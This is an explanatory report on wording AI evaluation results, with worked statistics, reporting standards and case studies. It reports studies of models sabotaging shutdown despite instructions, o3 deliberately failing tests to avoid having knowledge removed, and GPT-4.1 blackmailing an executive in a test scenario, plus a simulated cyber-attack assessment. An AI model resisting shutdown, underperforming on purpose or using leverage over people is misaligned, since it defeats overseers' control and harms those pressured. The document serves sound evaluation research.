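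Palisade replied with a larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere. The sabotage rate reached 97% in some conditions. Clearer instructions generally reduced resistance, and wording that suggested a threat to the model's survival also affected it. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules.

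These results are more compatible than the argument makes them seem. Ambiguity seems to explain much of the behaviour in the original test, but it can't fully explain sabotage that continues under a clear instruction. That sabotage isn't proof of self-preservation either, since a model trained to finish tasks may prioritise finishing the task over following the instruction. DeepMind's control also has a weakness, because the added sentence both resolved the ambiguity and told the model more firmly to comply. A firm enough instruction might suppress a behaviour whatever its cause.

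The rate of sabotage matters to an operator who needs the shutdown to work, whatever the model's motive. The evidence supports the claim that a named model interferes with shutdown at a stated rate under stated instructions. To claim that the model does this to survive, an evaluator would need conditions in which a model trying to survive would behave differently from one trying to complete its task. Thomson, who builds tools for studying evaluations, cites the dispute as an example of how much work it takes to choose between such explanations.

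### Missing controls in research on scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, mostly at UK AISI, compared research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits to their subjects. They also found that studies of scheming often lacked clear hypotheses and control conditions, and neglected the possibility that nothing unusual was happening.

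The criticism is strongest against claims about what models usually do or why they do it. An anecdote can still support the claim that a model can deceive, because one valid case is enough. To show that a case is valid, evaluators have to rule out that the model was following an instruction or acting out a story.

Some later work has included the missing controls. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues studied o3's deliberate failures on arithmetic questions after it had read that a high score would lead to the removal of its knowledge. They varied the instructions and the consequences of a high score, and concluded that following instructions did not fully explain the failures, which were at least partly caused by o3 avoiding consequences for its deployment or abilities. This resolves the complaint about controls for one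 behaviour in one family of artificial scenarios, but it doesn't establish how often o3 would deliberately fail in ordinary use.

Thomson has tried to make such controls routine with Prism, a tool in which AI agents run experiments on an evaluation. In one study, the agents examined a test that measures how often a model resorts to blackmail after learning from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The agents removed the sentences that encouraged the model to act independently, to see whether those sentences had caused the blackmail. Because any change to a prompt might affect the result, they also designed a placebo that replaced the sentences with neutral ones of similar length.

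In one round, removing the sentences appeared to cut GPT-4.1's blackmail from 85% to 62.5% of runs, according to an automatic scanner. A separate check of 25 transcripts from each condition found that the model had used the secret as leverage in all 50. The form of the blackmail seemed to change instead. Direct threats fell from 80% to 56% of the transcripts, though that difference could be chance in samples this small. In the other transcripts, the model made veiled threats or asked a third party to apply the pressure. The test's original scorers counted blackmail only if the model mentioned the secret directly in an email to the executive. An evaluator who relied on them could have reported that the prompt change made the model safer when it may only have made the blackmail less direct.

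## Deciding what the report may say

An evaluator who has finished testing has to choose a sentence, and most readers will see little else. Suppose the evaluator of the 200 programming faults now has these results, all invented:

- With one prompt and a basic harness, at up to $2 per fault, the model's repairs passed the hidden tests on 62% of the faults.
- Six prompts, including the original, gave 55%, 58%, 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% on the same faults.
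- The evaluator used 60 other faults to choose a review harness, in which a second copy of the model checks each repair. With the original prompt, the model then passed on 74% of 200 new faults from the same pool. Its score was still rising at the $2 limit.
- An outside team reran the original test with the evaluator's code and got 60%.

### Wording that the evidence supports

The table matches patterns of evidence to the strongest wording they support. M is the model tested and R is a rival.

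| Permitted wording | Evidence needed | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| "M scored S on these tasks in this setup" | One complete run, a full description of the setup, and transcripts that somebody has read | Broken tasks or leaked answers, which call for a corrected score |
| "M scored between L and U across these prompts" | Every prompt run on the same tasks, and every score reported | Dropping a prompt because of its score |
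| "M scores about S on tasks and prompts like these, within E" | Tasks and prompts sampled from a stated population, and an interval that covers both | A sample picked for convenience, which supports only L and U |
| "M reaches at least S with harness H and budget B" | A harness chosen on other tasks, and a score from new ones | Successes that came from cheating, which lower S |
| "M can do X" | Valid successes that recur on new tasks, a grader checked against people, and tasks that represent X | Successes on only part of X, which call for a narrower X |
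| "M ranks above R in this range" | Both models tested in every condition listed, with M clearly ahead in each | One reversal, after which the claim must name the conditions in which M leads |
| "M did not do X in any of N setups within budget B" | Failures on working tasks, after elicitation that has recovered hidden abilities in a test model | One valid success, which supports "can do X" |

The claims in the table differ in kind as well as strength, so a result doesn't have to support them in order. If a model reliably does X in one setup, the report can say it "can do X" even when the range of results across prompts is still unknown. The table omits "cannot do X" because no finite set of failures proves it.

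The six scores in the example support the sentence "M scored between 55% and 66% across these six prompts". If the errors in the scores had a correlation of 0.5, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst. The observed gap is 11 points, so the wording of the prompt probably affects the score. The sentence needs the words "these six" because another prompt could score outside the range. If the evaluator drew the six at random from old support tickets, a seventh drawn the same way would have a 2 in 7 chance of doing so.

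Random sampling would also justify a broader claim. The six scores average 61%, with a standard error of 1.64 points from the choice of prompts and about 3.45 from the choice of faults, which combine to √(1.64² + 3.45²) = 3.8 points. The report could then state that the model passes on about 61% of similar faults with similar prompts in the basic harness, with a 95% interval from 53% to 68%. It could not state this if the evaluator made up the six prompts instead of sampling them.

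The review harness supports an "at least" claim, because the evaluator chose it on other faults and the score was still rising. On these 200 new faults, the figure is 74%. For similar faults in general, the evaluator should allow for luck in the draw, which gives a 95% lower bound of

0.74 − 1.645 × √(0.74 × 0.26/200) = 0.69.

Reading the transcripts could lower both figures. If the model copied the official fix from the code's history in 10 of the 148 successes, the score would fall to 69% and the lower bound to 64%.

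The outside team's 60% is within the three-point margin that the evaluator set, so it supports the accuracy of the original result. The team used the same graders and harnesses, so its result doesn't extend the claim to others. If the team had got 45%, the evaluator should have published both scores and withheld any general claim until somebody found the cause of the difference.

Here are some sentences that a company might be tempted to print, with versions that the evidence supports.

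| Unsupported sentence | Problem | Supported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "M can fix 62% of software faults" | It omits the setup, and nobody has checked that repairs which pass the tests are sound | "With the original prompt and basic harness, M's repairs passed hidden tests on 62% of 200 faults" |
| "M's score is robust to the prompt" | The scores vary by 11 points, and the margin was three | "M scored between 55% and 66% across six prompts in the basic harness" |
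| "M can fix at most 74% of faults" | The score was still rising with budget | "M passed on 74% of 200 new faults in the review harness, at up to $2 each, and was still improving at that limit" |
| "Independent testers confirmed the 74%" | The outside team never ran the review harness | "An outside team reran the basic test with our code and got 60%" |
| "M beats R, which scored 58%" | R's score came from another company's setup | "We have not tested R under these conditions" |
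| "AI can now repair most software faults" | The evaluator tested one model on one pool of faults | Any of the sentences above |

The evaluator may also report that the review harness scored 12 points higher than the basic one. The 95% interval for that gain is wide, from 3 to 21 points, because the two scores came from different random samples of faults. Running the basic harness on the new faults too would narrow the interval.

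### Mixed results

A press officer may ask for a single figure. The average of 62% and 74% is 68%, which describes neither harness. "Between 55% and 74%" is accurate but unhelpful, since a reader can't tell whether to change the prompt or the harness to get the higher score. The evaluator should instead report the score as a function of the conditions:

| | Basic harness | Review harness |
|---|---|---|
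| Original prompt | 62% (outside team: 60%) | 74% on new faults, still rising at $2 |
| Five other prompts | 55% to 66% | Not tested |

The empty cell is as important as the others. Elicitation choices interact, so the prompts may not change the score by the same amount in both harnesses. For example, a reviewing copy of the model might catch the errors that a vague prompt causes, or it might repeat them.

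The grid also shows which test to run next. The hotel chain needs a model that repairs at least 55% of the faults its staff report. Results from the basic harness can't support the claim that the model does this, because the interval for similar faults and prompts starts at 53%. The review harness has a lower bound of 69%, so a new prompt would have to lower that by 14 points to reach the chain's minimum. The worst prompt in the basic harness lowered the repair rate by 7 points. Running the review harness on 200 of the chain's own faults, with the front desk's complaints as prompts, would test this directly for at most $400.

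AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a mixed result as a range, putting the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, and explains which test produced each end. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model AISI had tested for cyber skills, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treated the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also checked that the short tasks matched the same models with each other when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, which supports a claim about how the models rank across that range.

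The post also says that AISI's setup probably underestimates the open models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to elicit their abilities, and that the results don't support conclusions about abilities other than cyber skills. These statements tell the reader in which direction the result might be wrong and where it stops applying, which a general remark that "benchmarks have limitations" would not.

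Readers need a headline, and a grid of conditions lets a developer bury a bad result. The evaluator can address both problems by naming one cell as the main result before testing, then publishing all the others next to it. The main cell should be the one closest to the reader's use. For the hotel chain, that is the cell for whichever harness its engineers will install, even if the model scores higher with another.

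### How often papers generalise to "AI"

Academic papers often state much broader conclusions than their tests support. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Nearly all were published between January 2022 and April 2026. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each publication year.

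A language model labelled the abstracts, and its labels alone gave a share of about 42%. Two people coded 231 of the papers, and using their labels to correct for the model's errors raised the estimate by ten percentage points. The headline figure therefore relies heavily on a small human-coded sample, although even 42% would be a serious problem.

The papers also leave out settings that readers need. Among full texts on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% (111 of 524) disclosed whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Of the full texts, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation, and 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of only a quarter of the papers, and medicine and education were overrepresented in that quarter, so the full-text rates may not hold for the other papers.

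Readers could badly misjudge a model if a report omits several settings that each look minor, because their effects can compound. If each of nine settings reduced performance to 90% of what the best available setting would give, and their effects were independent, the model would reach only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its best performance. In practice the settings interact, so this calculation is only an illustration.

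The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available ones, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, and for those the audit assumed that the models were tested 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. The evidence that papers lag behind is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how far they lag.

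Gringras and Salahshoor are concerned about what happens when others cite the papers. They don't infer that the papers' conclusions are wrong, since a newer model might fail the same test. In a hypothetical example, a study tests a small, older model on medical diagnosis with no reasoning or tools, the abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. A careful methods section can't prevent this if the abstract omits the conditions. The sentence that states the result should therefore name the model and its main settings.

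### What current standards require

Five documents bear on how evaluators should report a result, and they cover different parts of the problem.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Guidance on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary; still a draft | Sound practice in choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Asks for qualified claims |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, Appendix 3 | Applies to companies that sign the code | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Sets qualities for the evaluation, from which the wording has to follow |
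| International Network guidance | Published July 2026 | Good practice in selecting and running automated evaluations | Leaves interpretation out of scope |
| *Eval Factsheets* | Published December 2025 | Answers to 27 questions about an evaluation | Asks for a clear scope |
| VERSIO-AI v1.2 | A proposal; its 60-day comment period has ended | 13 items about a published capability claim | Asks authors to declare which capability they claim |

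NIST released its draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but no final version has appeared. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and avoid overgeneralising, according to Executive Gov, a news site that covers the US government. In November, NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers uplift, or how much an AI system improves what people can do. It is open for comment until 22 February.

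The EU code has the most demanding requirements for evidence. In the code-repair example, the outside team's 60% helps show that the basic result is reproducible, but nobody has repeated the 74%. A company could therefore meet the reproducibility requirement for one number in its report but not for the headline number. Reading transcripts and checking the grader would support internal validity. External validity is the weakest point, since the evaluator hasn't compared the scores with repairs on the hotel chain's own software.

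The International Network's guidance advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, state what the definition excludes, and measure any component skills separately. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, but it notes that the definition limits the claims evaluators can later make. For example, if an evaluator defined the target as "repairing faults in short Python functions", a good score wouldn't justify a claim about software engineering.

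*Eval Factsheets*, by researchers at Meta, documents who made an evaluation and why, what it measures, where its data come from, how it scores answers, and what threatens its validity. It includes a question about purpose because a test built to guide developers may be a poor way for a buyer to choose between products. But a factsheet describes only the benchmark, which two companies could run with different harnesses, so readers would also need a separate record of each run.

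Gringras and Salahshoor propose the VERSIO-AI checklist to supply part of that record. Its three core items are the exact model version, the capability claimed, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these takes about two sentences. For the code-repair example, the sentences might be: "We tested M, version of 3 September 2026, with reasoning effort set to high. Our conclusions concern that version's repairs in the two harnesses described, and no other AI system." Any paper has room for this, but the core items leave out the harness and budget, which account for the largest difference in the example, so an evaluator should add both.

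Following any of the five documents would improve the evidence or its description, but none gives a rule for deciding which statement a pattern of scores justifies. Two evaluators could therefore follow all the guidance and still describe the same results very differently.

### Cost and urgent warnings

Testing every combination is expensive. Six prompts, two harnesses and five runs of each of 200 faults would take 12,000 runs, or up to $24,000 at $2 each. The example uses 1,600 runs, not counting tuning, which cost at most $3,200 in total. The original test alone cost at most $400. Longer tasks cost more per run. A run of up to 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten runs in each of 12 setups would cost about $10,200 for one model.

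These sums are small for a leading developer but large for many university groups. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that only well-funded laboratories will be able to test the strongest models properly if grants don't pay for access, and they suggest that funders cover the cost. The International Network advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

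A limited budget justifies running fewer tests, but not claiming more than those tests support. An evaluator who can afford only one setup can still publish "M scored 62% in this setup." A broader claim about M requires the more expensive tests, and an evaluator who hasn't run them can leave that claim out.

Delay is a more serious objection, because a warning is of little use once a dangerous model has spread. But most warnings are claims that a model can do something, and one valid success may be enough to support such a claim.

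*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how quickly evaluators can publish a qualified result. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which nobody could withdraw the model. UK AISI and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their assessment on 23 July. They called the results preliminary, explained that the way the model was hosted had limited which tests they could run, and gave their estimate of its overall capability a wider error interval because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

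Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. They stated the limit of 100 million tokens and noted that the network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built in for an attacker. Reporting these conditions is good practice, but the conclusion covers a class of systems, and the success came from one simulated network. Saying that the model "completed an attack on one such network" would have been safer and just as alarming.

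One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, since the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Delaying such a warning until the model succeeds again would also be a mistake, because if the true rate is 10%, ten more attempts have a 35% chance of all failing. Reading the transcript of the one success is faster and can show whether the model carried out the attack or exploited a fault in the test.

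An urgent report should contain at least the following:

1. The exact model version, the date, and whether reasoning and safeguards were on.
2. The harness, tools, budget and starting access. If the prompt would help attackers, the evaluator can give it privately to those who need to check the result.
3. The number of attempts and successes, including attempts in setups that failed.
4. Confirmation that a person who knows the subject has read the transcripts of the successes and found no shortcut or broken task.
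5. A main sentence limited to the conditions tested, and the most important differences between those conditions and real use.
6. The word "preliminary", a list of the tests still to come, and a date for the update.

This minimum is enough to support a warning but not a reassurance. On the benchmark of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 flaws on average. Even if the 41 flaws were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 7% on similar flaws in the same setup, and all 41 came from one component of the Chrome browser. The institutes wrote that the model "failed to develop" such exploits in these tests. A company in a hurry to release a model could truthfully write the same about its own results. But it would need to do the much slower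 search across harnesses and budgets before it could tell a regulator that attackers with stated resources won't succeed.
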